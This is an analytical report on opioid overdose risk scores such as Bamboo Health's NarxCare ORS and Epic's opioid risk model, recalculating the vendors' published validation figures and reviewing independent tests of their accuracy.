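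Patients who get opioids from many doctors may well die of overdose more often, and a model can use that pattern to predict risk without any information about why a particular patient saw six doctors. But the doctor deciding what to prescribe needs to know why, because a patient who is misusing the drug might need addiction treatment, while one who relies on urgent care centers might just need a regular doctor.

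### Deaths from drugs outside the database

The drugs killing Americans were already changing when Bamboo Health collected its training data. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* covers 9,419 opioid-related overdose deaths in West Virginia from 2005 to 2020. For most of the period before 2015, prescription opioids were involved in more of these deaths than heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. From about 2015, illicit opioids were involved in the majority. The company trained its model in a different state, but the shift in West Virginia came in the middle of the 2013–2016 training period.

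Fentanyl has since become involved in most overdose deaths. *Detection of Illegally Manufactured Fentanyls and Carfentanil in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Tanz, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that illegally made fentanyls were detected in roughly 70% to 80% of US overdose deaths between 2021 and 2024. The share was lower in the West but rose from 48.5% to 66.5%. *Longitudinal patterns of fentanyl utilisation (medical versus illicit sources)* reports that synthetic opioids were involved in about 92% of opioid-related overdose deaths in 2023.

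*Drugs involved in Kentucky drug poisoning deaths* links death certificates to PDMP records for 2,248 residents who died in 2021. Fentanyl or a close chemical relative was involved in 1,568 of the deaths (69.8%), but only 3% of those people had received a fentanyl prescription at any time since 2008. Only about a quarter of all 2,248 residents had received any controlled drug from a pharmacy in the month before death. Among people whose deaths involved the sedative clonazepam, 43.6% had received it from a pharmacy in the month before death, the closest match for any drug.

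Prescription records might still help identify people at risk from illicit drugs. More than 80% of the people who died in Kentucky had received a prescription opioid since 2008, and some may have moved from prescribed to illicit opioids. But the share who had received one was similar whether or not an opioid was involved in the death. The study also has no comparison group of living residents, many of whom will have received an opioid over those 13 years.

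Bamboo Health concedes that illicit opioids became a much larger cause of overdose death after the training period. It states that the drugs in the ORS data are now less likely to be involved in a death than when it developed the score. A doctor can therefore achieve less by acting on the score. If a patient's main danger is fentanyl from a dealer, that danger remains and may increase when the doctor refuses to prescribe oxycodone.

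### Diagnoses and treatment as signs of addiction

A model that predicts OUD avoids some of these problems, since addiction is closer to what a doctor may be able to treat. But its developers need to know which past patients had OUD, and medical records don't reliably show this. *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians by Robert Hurley and colleagues. In the previous year, 87.3% had recognized opioid misuse in at least one patient, but only 61.2% had documented it. The most common reason for not recording it, given by 38.5%, was fear of stigmatizing the patient.

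These are percentages of clinicians, so they don't show how many patients lack a diagnosis. They are also self-reported, and they concern misuse, which is broader than OUD. Even so, a model that predicts diagnoses partly predicts which doctors record them. If doctors record misuse more readily in some patients than in others, the model will reproduce that difference. A model that matched the records perfectly would look accurate even though it repeated their omissions.

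The diagnoses doctors record can be too broad. Reps and colleagues counted "unspecified drug abuse" along with opioid abuse and dependency in what they describe as a proxy for opioid use disorder. Some patients with the unspecified diagnosis may have had a problem with a different drug.

Epic's score predicts whether a patient will either be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (OUD) or overdose. Stephanie Hooker, who worked on the score's external validation, told Filter in *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* that this excludes everyone who already has OUD, because they already have one of the outcomes. The model therefore cannot predict overdoses among people with diagnosed OUD, one of the groups in which an overdose warning would be most useful. It also treats an overdose and a first diagnosis as the same outcome, although a first diagnosis may be when a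 patient finally gets treatment.

Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) don't record diagnoses, so Wang and colleagues treated starting medication for opioid use disorder (OUD) as a sign of the disorder. About 1% of the patients in their California data started such medication. The researchers acknowledge that starting it mainly reflects access to treatment and doctors' prescribing habits. Their measure therefore misses people with untreated OUD. It counts patients who find a doctor willing to prescribe buprenorphine, though some of them don't have OUD, because doctors also prescribe the drug for chronic pain.

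### Why addiction treatment raises the ORS

Methadone and buprenorphine reduce deaths from opioid overdose when doctors use them to treat addiction, according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine's policy statement *Morphine Milligram Equivalents for Medications for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)* (2021). But both drugs can raise a patient's ORS.

In version 1, part of the reason is that Bamboo Health counts MOUD in its totals of morphine milligram equivalents (MME). ASAM gives the usual maintenance dose of methadone as 60 to 120 milligrams a day, which converts to between 600 and 1,440 MME. Version 1's threshold for a high-dose prescription is 120 MME a day, so these doses are five to twelve times the threshold. ASAM states that buprenorphine may work better at 16 milligrams a day or more than at lower doses. Any conversion factor above 7.5 would put a 16-milligram dose over the threshold.

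The conversion is especially misleading for buprenorphine, a partial agonist, meaning it activates opioid receptors less fully than drugs such as morphine do. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *CDC Clarifies Opioid Guideline Dosage Thresholds* quotes the CDC as saying that overdose risk is not expected to rise with the dose in the same way. The CDC removed buprenorphine's conversion factor from the data files that PDMPs and insurers use. The CDC's archived *Data Resources* page warns against comparing doses for addiction treatment with thresholds meant for pain treatment.

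The American Medical Association's update *Jan. 11, 2018* (2018) says the CDC clarified its position after ASAM reported that patients were being denied care because their MME calculations included buprenorphine. ASAM wants PDMPs to leave buprenorphine out of these calculations altogether, along with methadone for addiction. It warns that applying pain thresholds to addiction treatment could increase overdose deaths. In September 2023, more than five years after the CDC's clarification, Bamboo Health's documentation for version 1 still included MOUD in the dose totals. The company told clinicians to be "mindful" of the effect and to check the prescriptions.

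Removing MOUD from the dose totals would not solve the whole problem, because people who take MOUD have usually had OUD, which is itself dangerous. In this invented example, 100,000 people have PDMP records:

| Group | Patients | Risk of overdose death within a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUD, taking MOUD | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| OUD, not taking MOUD | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| No OUD | 96,000 | 0.05% | 48 |

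The database records who takes MOUD but not who has untreated OUD, so a model would combine the last two groups. Together they have 108 deaths among 99,000 people, or about 0.11%. Patients on MOUD die at about nine times that rate, even though the treatment halves their risk. A model fitted to these records would correctly associate MOUD with death. If a doctor stopped the drug because of a high score, the patient's risk would double from 1% to 2%, but the version 1 score would fall as the old doses dropped out of the totals.

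Among the people who died in Bamboo Health's 2013–2016 training data, 7% had used medications for opioid use disorder (MOUD), compared with 23% in the 2017–2023 data the company used to test the model. The company attributes the increase to wider use of MOUD and says that MOUD use can significantly affect a patient's Overdose Risk Score (ORS).

Some of the difference between the two percentages may be regional, because the datasets come from different states. Both percentages also cover only people who died, so without the same figures for living patients they cannot show whether people on MOUD were more or less likely to die than others. But if MOUD use increased as the company reports, addiction treatment made up a larger part of the recorded MME, and the model kept using weights from the earlier period.

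Version 2 drops the dose totals but gives its largest weight to a history of medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD). A separate MOUD input is easier to interpret than a very large morphine equivalent because a doctor can see that the score partly reflects a past addiction, though not whether the treatment is helping.

In the Kentucky study, a third of the people who died had received buprenorphine for OUD at some point since 2008, but only 6.1% had received it in the month before death. This is consistent with the drug protecting people while they took it, but doesn't prove it, because the study had no comparison group.

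Bamboo Health offers an alert called MOUD Clarity, which identifies patients whose treatment may have lapsed. On the alert's help page, it warns that poor adherence could lead to relapse and a higher risk of overdose. A leaflet presents the alert as a way for providers to know when to step in and keep treatment going (Bamboo Health, 2025). The alert and the ORS can both be right, because patients on MOUD can be at higher risk than other patients but at lower risk than they would be without it. But a doctor deciding whether to renew buprenorphine needs to compare the patient's risk with and without treatment, and the ORS compares the patient with other people.

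### When a marker of risk is enough

Risk prediction can still be useful when a doctor doesn't know why a patient is at high risk, provided that the response helps high-risk patients whatever the cause. One such response is to supply naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. If having naloxone at home prevented one overdose death in five (another invented figure), it would cut a 1.1% risk by about 0.2 percentage points. The reduction would be the same for the dependent woman and the man with back pain, because it depends on how likely an overdose is, not on whether the prescription raises or lowers that risk.

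Doctors often use risk scores this way. Statins reduce the risk of a heart attack by roughly the same proportion in many different patients, so those at higher risk generally have more to gain. But refusing an opioid can lower one patient's risk and raise another's, so a doctor who knows only that a patient is at high risk can't tell whether refusing would reduce that risk or increase it.

Some programs pair their warnings with suitable responses. In guidance on a PDMP notice about past overdoses, the Ohio Board of Pharmacy says the notice is meant to coordinate care and improve access to MOUD, and that doctors should not use it to end their relationship with a patient. STORM's developers intended its scores to help providers choose patients for a case review. Reps and colleagues suggest that clinicians could spend more time explaining the risks of opioids to patients with high scores. A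 mistaken prediction would still take up time and might cause some stigma, but the recommended response does not take away anyone's medication.

Bamboo Health similarly defends the ORS as a reason to look more closely at the patient's prescriptions, which is a reasonable use for a marker of risk. But in a fact sheet, Bamboo Health (2023) also states that the score, considered alongside other factors, helps providers identify a need for "frequent monitoring, dose taper and/or naloxone". High risk alone can justify monitoring and naloxone, but a taper changes the treatment, so it requires evidence that similar patients do better on a lower dose.

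McElfresh and colleagues found the same confusion in the company's other material. Marketing documents described the ORS as a way of raising awareness, while user guides recommended particular actions for particular ranges of scores. They found no document stating which outcome NarxCare was supposed to improve, such as overdoses, naloxone prescriptions or referrals to pain and addiction specialists.

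## What the vendor's own validation figures show

A score can help doctors decide who needs naloxone, or whose prescriptions to read more closely, only if it picks out the right people. Bamboo Health has published test results for both versions of the Overdose Risk Score (ORS). It reports a positive predictive value (PPV) of 75% for version 1, which would normally mean that three out of four flagged patients die of an overdose. Based on the company's other figures, the PPV among real patients is probably well under 1%.

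### A sample that starts from the deaths

The company trained the score with a case-control design, in which researchers select people who have had the outcome (the cases) and a comparison group of people who haven't (the controls). The cases were 5,247 people in one Midwestern state who died of an unintentional overdose, confirmed by autopsy, between 2013 and 2016. The controls were about 525,000 patients with prescriptions for controlled drugs in the same period, matched to the cases by age and gender.

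Bamboo Health doesn't name the state, but it is probably Ohio, because the tutorial *Overdose Risk Score* describes a case-control study of Ohio's overdose deaths from 2014. About 94% of the sample was urban. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how the score performs in different groups of patients.

The design suits a rare outcome. A random sample of 10,000 patients from a PDMP might include ten who die of an overdose within a year, too few to fit a model. But with this design the developers choose the death rate in the sample, so it doesn't reflect the rate among patients.

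In the webinar *How to Predict Overdose Death with PDMP Data and Advanced Analytics* (Garner, Huizenga and Speights, 2017), the director of Ohio's PDMP and two Appriss employees described a sample with 100 controls per death and called its 1% death rate "artificial". They had matched 1,687 of Ohio's 2,482 unintentional overdose deaths in 2014 to PDMP records. The database covered about 4 million patients a year, so the actual death rate was about 4 in 10,000.

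The sample had 100 controls for each death, or about 168,700 living patients, which is one in 24 of the 4 million. Each living patient in the sample therefore represents about 24 in the state, while each person who died represents one. In the webinar's results, 20.5% of the people who scored 900 or more had died. For every 1,000 such people, there were 205 deaths and 795 living patients, and those 795 represent about 19,000 people in the state. The share of Ohio patients with such scores who died would then be about 1.1%, not 20.5%.

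Comparisons between groups do survive this kind of sampling. An odds ratio is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If the sample inflates the odds of death 24 times in both groups, the 24 cancels out. In the logistic regression equation, only the starting value changes:

b₀ (in the sample) = b₀ (in the population) + log 24

Because the other coefficients stay the same, a model built this way can still estimate that one patient's odds of death are five times another's. A doctor would also need the coefficients and the sampling ratio to turn that into a probability for either patient, and the company publishes neither.

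### What matching hides

Because of the matching, the training sample can't show whether men are at higher risk, but the company's figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Men made up 68% of the deaths but 41% of the Mid-Atlantic reference population in Bamboo Health's 2024 manual. With that population as the comparison group, men's odds of dying would be about three times women's, though the two states differ.

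If men both die more often and use more pharmacies, a researcher who wants to know whether the number of pharmacies matters can use matching to keep gender from distorting the answer. But matching discards information that is useful for prediction. Version 1 would give a 40-year-old man and an 80-year-old woman the same score if their prescriptions were the same.

### Where the 75% comes from

For the training data, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 81%, a PPV of 75% and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome) of 66%. The PPV depends on the base rate, here written as π:

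PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

If exactly half the sample died, π and 1 − π are equal and cancel out:

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.19) = 0.75

The same calculation gives a negative predictive value of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.43), or about 65%, which matches the published 66% allowing for rounding. Both figures are therefore calculated as if half the people scored had died. The company's document doesn't mention this, and the sample it describes had about 100 living patients for every death.

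Developers often balance the two groups when they train a model on a rare outcome, which is fine, but a PPV from a balanced sample doesn't apply to any real group of patients. The next table shows the PPV recalculated for lower base rates. All recalculations in this section are this report's own.

| Share of patients who die of an overdose | PPV | Flagged patients per death |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.3 |
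| 1%, as in the training sample | 2.9% | 34 |
| 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 334 |

One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for patients in a PDMP. The Ohio figures give about 0.4 per 1,000 in a year. *Development and validation of an overdose risk prediction tool* (Gellad, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 1.2 per 1,000 in six months among Pennsylvania patients.

A score with a PPV of 0.3% can still be useful. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 0.05% of unflagged patients would die, so flagged patients would be between five and six times as likely to die as unflagged ones. That difference could justify offering flagged patients naloxone. But a pharmacist who reads "75%" and refuses to fill a prescription has been badly misled about that patient's risk.

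The 75% figure can mislead researchers too. Wang and colleagues used it as a benchmark for the models they rebuilt and couldn't explain why theirs scored so much lower, although the difference in base rates alone would produce a large gap.

### The test in a second state

Garner and colleagues checked their 2014 model against Ohio's deaths from 2013 and 2015 and reported that it was stable. Bamboo Health later ran a harder test on version 1, using about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients from a different state between 2017 and 2023. The table compares the two sets of results, with the three highest training bands combined. The company rounded the later counts to protect patients' anonymity.

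| ORS version 1 | Deaths, 2013–2016 | Others | Odds ratio | Deaths, 2017–2023 | Others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1,108 | 193,636 | 1 | 210 | 21,000 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 1,669 | 258,183 | 1.1 | 90 | 6,000 | 1.5 |
| 300–399 | 938 | 47,698 | 3.4 | 45 | 2,900 | 1.6 |
| 400–499 | 702 | 16,357 | 7.5 | 20 | 1,300 | 1.6 |
| 500–599 | 438 | 6,200 | 12.4 | 22 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 600–999 | 392 | 3,173 | 21.6 | 13 | 300 | 4.4 |
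| Total | 5,247 | 525,247 | | 400 | 32,000 | |

In the later data, 210 of the 400 people who died (52.5%) had scores in the lowest band, compared with 21% in the training data. Part of this increase reflects a general drop in scores rather than a loss of accuracy, because the share of living patients in the lowest band also rose, from 37% to 66%.

A cutoff of 300 gives a fairer comparison because it flags a similar share of living patients in both datasets, 14% in the training data and 16% in the later data. Among people who died, it flags 47% in the training data and 25% in the later data.

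If one person who died and one who didn't are picked at random, the person who died has the higher score about 68% of the time in the training data and 58% of the time in the second state. These figures are calculated from the table, counting two people in the same band as half a success. Guessing which of the two died would be right 50% of the time.

The designers wanted risk to double about every 100 points. In the training data, risk hardly changes between the two lowest bands, then triples, then roughly doubles, then rises more slowly. In the second state, it is almost flat from 200 to 499.

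The odds ratios the company reports for the highest scores have also fallen. In the 2017 webinar, the odds of death were 329 times as high for people who scored 900 or more as for people who scored below 200. In the 2023 document, the odds ratio for scores of 800 or more is 29.3 in the training data. The webinar model had about a dozen inputs and version 1 has nine, which may explain some of the difference, but the document doesn't discuss the change.

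The simpler narcotic Narx Score, which isn't fitted to deaths, had an odds ratio of 15.5 for scores of 500 to 599 in the webinar, slightly higher than the 12.4 for version 1 of the ORS in the same band. The comparison is loose because Garner and colleagues used each person's highest narcotic score in the year before death, and the two scores are spread differently across the bands. Still, it gives reason to question how much fitting the ORS to deaths improved its predictions.

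### Accuracy figures that don't match the table

For the second state, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 41%. Flagging 59% of patients at random would, on average, have flagged 59% of the people who died and left 41% of the others unflagged. The ORS was therefore four percentage points better than random flagging on sensitivity and no better on specificity.

The published PPV of 52% is again correct only if half the patients died, since 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.59) is 0.52. At a base rate of 1%, the PPV would be about 1.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag would raise the estimate of a patient's risk to 1.07 in 1,000.

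These figures depend on where the company set the cutoff, which it doesn't disclose. None of the cutoffs between bands produces them:

| Version 1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, published | 57% | 81% |
| Training data, cutoff of 200 | 79% | 37% |
| Training data, cutoff of 300 | 47% | 86% |
| Second state, published | 63% | 41% |
| Second state, cutoff of 200 | 47.5% | 66% |
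| Second state, cutoff of 300 | 25% | 84% |

A cutoff between 200 and 300 could give the published training figures. But in the second state, a cutoff of 200 already misses more than half the deaths, so a sensitivity of 63% would need a lower one. The company either lowered the cutoff for the second test or calculated these statistics on a different set of people from the one in its table.

The table is more favorable to the score than the published pair. At a cutoff of 200, sensitivity is 13 points higher than if the software flagged the same share of patients at random. But Garner and colleagues reported a gap of about 48 points at the best cutoff on Ohio records they had held back from training. The best cutoff in the second state may lie inside a band, so the gap there is at least 13 points.

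### The company's explanations

Bamboo Health points first to the size of the sample, which included very few patients with scores of 700 or more. That makes the results for the highest bands unreliable, but it doesn't account for the main result. The 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation) for the 500–599 odds ratio is 11.0 to 13.8 in the training data and 2.7 to 6.8 in the second state. Chance alone would also move a percentage based on 210 deaths out of 400 by only about five points in either direction, and the actual percentage was more than 30 points higher than in the training data.

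The company's other explanations are the wider use of medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD), which inflates the dose totals in version 1, and the growing number of deaths from illicit opioids, which PDMPs don't record. Both are plausible, but they also describe the conditions in which doctors now see the score, so they are reasons to trust the second set of results more than the first.

The test can't show how much each change contributed, because the company changed the state and the period at the same time. Running version 1 on later deaths in the original state would help separate their effects. In September 2023 the company said it planned to update its figures with larger samples from other states. The November 2024 manual still relies on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients from one state.

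### Whether version 2 does better

In 2023 Bamboo Health said that recent tests had confirmed the "increased performance" of version 2. The figures in its 2024 manual seem to support this. In the second state, sensitivity rises from 63% to 75%, specificity from 41% to 73%, and PPV from 52% to 73%. These PPVs again assume that half the patients died. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, version 2's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 0.28%.

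The manual's results by score band look much less impressive. The highest training bands again appear as one.

| ORS version 2 | Deaths, 2013–2016 | Others | Odds ratio | Deaths, 2017–2023 | Others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 100 | 170,501 | 1 | 20 | 5,500 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 337 | 110,968 | 5.2 | 80 | 5,700 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 1,646 | 195,920 | 14.3 | 180 | 13,100 | 3.8 |
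| 400–499 | 1,340 | 34,924 | 64.3 | 90 | 5,200 | 4.7 |
| 500–999 | 1,824 | 12,934 | 240 | 30 | 1,700 | 4.8 |

In the training data, a person who died has a higher score than a person who didn't about 84% of the time with version 2, compared with 68% with version 1. In the second state, the figure rounds to 58% for both versions. Score bands hide differences between the patients within them, and version 1 puts two thirds of the second state's patients in a single band, so its true figure may be further from 58% than version 2's. Still, the table shows no sign of a large improvement there.

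It is also very hard to reconcile with the published sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 73%. A cutoff of 300 gives a sensitivity of 75%, because 300 of the 400 people who died scored at least that much, but a specificity of only 36%. To raise the specificity to 73%, the cutoff would have to be higher than the scores of almost nine in ten living patients in the 300–399 band. The sensitivity would then stay at 75% only if practically all of the 180 people in that band who died scored at or above the new cutoff. If their scores were spread through the band like those of the living patients, the sensitivity would be about 35%.

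The company may have calculated the published statistics on a separate, balanced sample. If so, the people in that sample must have had quite different scores from the people in the table, and the company should explain in the manual who they were.

Part of the large gain in the training data may come from adding age and gender, if the company dropped the matching that would have cancelled out their effect. That part of the gain would not come from information in patients' prescription records.

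Version 2 seems to identify a group at lower risk. In the second state, 5% of the people who died scored below 200, compared with about 18% of those who survived. Above 200, the risk of death differs little by score. Patients who scored 500 or more had odds of death about 26% higher than patients who scored 200 to 299, and with 30 deaths in one group and 80 in the other, that difference could easily be due to chance.

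High scores may also be more common than the company suggests. Bamboo Health says publicly that about 90% of patients have an ORS below 400, though it adds that this varies with the data. That figure matches version 2's training data, but in the second state only 78% of patients scored below 400. More than 98% of the patients there who scored 400 or above had not died of an overdose, even though the sample had far more deaths than a real population would.

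## Independent tests of opioid risk scores

Researchers outside Bamboo Health could test the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) properly if they had patients' actual scores and knew which patients later overdosed. They can't calculate the scores themselves because the company hasn't published the coefficients, so most have tested something close to the ORS, such as the narcotic Narx Score, a model rebuilt from the company's documents, or Epic's opioid risk score.

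### The narcotic score and a questionnaire

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program*, compared the narcotic score with patients' own reports. They surveyed adults picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies of a national chain. According to a Bamboo Health press release (2021), these were Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and 1,523 people took part.

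Participants completed the ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use and the problems it causes. The researchers used machine learning to find the narcotic-score cutoffs that best matched the questionnaire's low, moderate and high risk levels. The table combines the moderate and high levels and shows each group as a share of all participants.

| | Moderate or high risk on the ASSIST | Low risk on the ASSIST | Total |
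|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high narcotic score | 32.3% | 17.2% | 49.5% |
| Low narcotic score | 13.4% | 37.0% | 50.4% |
| Total | 45.7% | 54.2% | 99.9% |

The score and the questionnaire agreed for 69.3% of participants. Each put roughly half of them in the higher-risk group, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Measured against the questionnaire, the score's sensitivity works out to 71% and its specificity to 68%. The score flagged 32% of the people the questionnaire rated as low risk. Buonora and colleagues report a false positive rate of 17% because they divide the number of false positives by all participants.

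The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Version 1 of the ORS had an AUC of about 0.58 for overdose deaths in Bamboo Health's second state.

Cochran and colleagues nevertheless credit the score with "high accuracy (86.5%)" in producing information a pharmacist can act on. That figure, the sum of 37.0%, 32.3% and 17.2%, includes false positives as successes. They reason that people wrongly flagged tended to report more pain and disability, so a pharmacist who followed up might find pain that needed treatment. That is a fair reason to ask these people about pain, but a score that flagged every customer would reach 100% on this measure, because only missed cases count against it.

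The missed cases matter more for preventing overdoses because these people reported more past overdoses and more substance use, with odds ratios for substance use between 1.81 and 12.66. A score built on pharmacy records would predictably miss them.

Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire. A patient who misuses opioids but denies it in a survey counts as a false positive if the score is high, which makes the score look worse than it is. The choice of participants probably makes the score look better. According to Syfrah (2019), a site that republishes trial registrations, the researchers excluded patients in treatment for cancer and patients filling only buprenorphine, two groups in which a PDMP-based score is especially likely to mislead.

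The results may also differ elsewhere. Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *CTN-0138*, the protocol for a follow-up trial, that the sample was largely white and came from one region. They also estimate that 20% to 40% of people who get opioids from community pharmacies misuse them. The positive predictive value in the survey was 65%, but it would be about 36% if only 20% of patients had risky use and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

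### How Bamboo Health advertised the result

CTN Dissemination Library's *CTN-0093*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, rates the narcotic score's accuracy as "fair" for detecting recent risky use of prescription opioids. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not find out whether people with high scores went on to overdose or develop an addiction.

Bamboo Health's press release also first describes the study as a test of the narcotic score against the ASSIST. But it then quotes the company's president, Rob Cohen, as saying the study confirms NarxCare's ability to help clinicians assess "a patient's risk of unintentional overdose death". The researchers recorded no deaths and didn't test the ORS.

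A later advertisement, Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022), refers to the validity of "the Narx Scores" in the plural, although the researchers didn't evaluate the sedative or stimulant scores. It also states that NarxCare helps clinicians assess vulnerability to opioid use disorder (OUD), a diagnosis that a screening questionnaire can't establish. To the company's credit, both documents repeat its warning against relying on a score alone.

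According to Buonora and colleagues, the company cited the study on its website as evidence that NarxCare improves outcomes for people who take opioids. The study was a survey and didn't change anyone's treatment, so it can't show that.

### Rebuilding the ORS from its documentation

Wang and colleagues tried to approximate the ORS more closely. They took the inputs for version 1 from Bamboo Health's 2023 document and fitted their own models to two sets of records, California's PDMP from 2010 to 2023 and a national insurance-claims database from 2006 to 2022. Besides logistic regression, they tried neural networks and other methods that can detect more complicated patterns. They also added data about patients' neighborhoods, such as income and education. They set aside about 6.7 million observations from the California records for testing.

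Precision (PPV) ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 across Wang and colleagues' models, far below the 0.75 that Bamboo Health reported. They conclude that no reasonable reconstruction from the published inputs comes close to the company's figures. They suggest that the company may use inputs it hasn't disclosed, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the company's precision of 0.75 assumes half the patients have the outcome. In the California data, about 1% of patients started medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD), and in the insurance data, about one patient in nine had a diagnosis code for an opioid-related adverse event. The next table applies the company's published sensitivity of 57% and specificity of 81% at those rates. F1, which Wang and colleagues also compared, is a kind of average of precision and sensitivity.

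| Share of patients with the outcome | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in Bamboo Health's calculation | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 11%, as in the insurance data | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1%, as in the California data | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Range Wang and colleagues found | 0.01–0.32 | 0.02–0.39 |

A model exactly as good as the company claims would therefore have produced precision and F1 values within the ranges the researchers found. They rebalanced their training data because the outcomes were rare, but that didn't make the outcomes more common among the test patients.

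Their models also differ from the ORS in predicting MOUD or a diagnosis code instead of overdose death, and patients who start buprenorphine may have quite different records from patients who die. The insurance data don't identify pharmacies, so the models lack the number of pharmacies, the second most important input in version 1. The published list of inputs doesn't include sedative doses either, which account for two of version 1's nine inputs. The researchers also fitted new weights, so their models would have differed from the ORS even with the same inputs.

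Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the different outcomes limit the comparison, and they don't claim that the ORS is wrong. But their results also can't support a suspicion that it uses hidden inputs. Their measures don't include an AUC, which would have helped because it doesn't depend on how common the outcome is.

Their study is stronger as evidence about secrecy. A well-equipped team with millions of records could not tell whether the company's accuracy figures were good or bad, partly because the company didn't explain how it calculated them.

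### Epic's score in 92 clinics

Epic's opioid risk score has had a more direct test, because the researchers could take the scores from patients' medical records. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues published *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* on February 17, 2026. They studied 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 from three health systems who had a primary care visit between April 2021 and December 2022 and no earlier diagnosis of OUD. According to Filter, the study covered 92 clinics in Pennsylvania, Minneapolis and the area around the Minnesota–North Dakota border.

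The researchers took each patient's first available score in that period and checked whether an OUD diagnosis or an overdose (an "event") followed within 12 months.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

(The paper's abstract gives 699,926 for the patients correctly left unflagged, which would make the total four too high.)

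The score flagged 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an event, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Its specificity was 99.65% and its positive predictive value was 6.9%. Flagged patients were about 22 times as likely to have an event as unflagged ones, but the score flagged so few patients that more than nine in ten events occurred in the low-risk group.

These results are easy to describe misleadingly. In *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, Anson mentions a "false positive rate of 92.2%", but 92.2% is the share of events that the score missed; 93.1% of its flags were false alarms. He also notes that predictions for low-risk patients were right 99.7% of the time. But only 0.3% of all the patients had an event, so a doctor who assumed that every patient was at low risk would have been right just as often.

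The outcome has weaknesses too. Some of the 2,480 apparent false alarms may have been patients with undiagnosed addiction. The patients also came from a clinical trial that was still running. Rossom (2023), in *Pragmatic Clinical Trial to Improve Screening and Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder*, describes what appears to be the same trial, in which some clinics had software that prompted doctors to screen for and diagnose OUD. Those clinics may have recorded diagnoses that others would have missed. Neither problem is likely to explain why the score missed more than 2,000 events.

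Epic did not comment before Filter published its article. A review of 22 studies of Epic's other prediction tools found average AUCs between 0.62 and 0.79 and lower accuracy than Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of those studies concerned first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate its models locally. That response did not cover the opioid score, which, according to Filter, was trained on data from 2015 to 2018.

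### Why a good ranking can miss most patients

Hooker and colleagues call the score's discrimination "excellent" because its c-statistic, also called the AUC, was 0.815. This statistic measures how well the score ranked all 704,764 patients and does not depend on where Epic set the cutoff.

Epic's cutoff flags only about one patient in 260, so many patients who later had an event could have scored well above average and still fallen below the cutoff.

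A rough calculation shows how the two results fit together. Suppose that the scores of patients with and without an event follow two bell curves of equal width. A c-statistic of 0.815 then puts the averages of the two groups about 1.27 standard deviations apart. If the cutoff leaves 99.65% of the patients without an event unflagged, it should catch about 7.7% of those with one, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The same assumption gives estimates for lower cutoffs:

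| Specificity | Sensitivity | Patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.65% (observed) | 7.8% | 2,665 | 6.9% |
| 95% | 35% | about 36,000 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | about 71,000 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 67% | about 142,000 | 1.1% |

To catch half of the events, the clinics would have to flag about one patient in ten, and more than 98% of the flags would be false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable for offering naloxone, but not for refusing a prescription.

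Epic seems to have set its cutoff to limit false alarms. According to Filter, doctors should expect one in ten flagged patients to have an event. When only one patient in 300 has an event, only a very high cutoff can come near that rate, and even then the actual rate was lower (95% confidence interval, 6.0% to 7.9%). Hooker told Filter that even one in ten means too many false alarms for clinical practice.

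The score was also poorly calibrated, so its predicted probabilities didn't match how often the outcome occurred. In a well-calibrated model, about 2% of the patients with a predicted risk of 2% have the outcome. The c-statistic doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If Epic halved every patient's predicted risk, the c-statistic would stay at 0.815, but a doctor who read the number as a probability would be misled.

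Cutoffs caused similar problems in the US military. *Evaluation of an Opioid Overdose Composite Risk Score Cutoff* (Dunham, Highland and colleagues, 2022) tested RIOSORD, an index that was meant for veterans and is unrelated to NarxCare. The study compared 95 active-duty service members who had overdosed with 950 who hadn't, all of whom had received an opioid in 2018 or 2019. Only 22 of the 95 who had overdosed met the Defense Department's cutoff, although the index had a c-statistic of 0.77.

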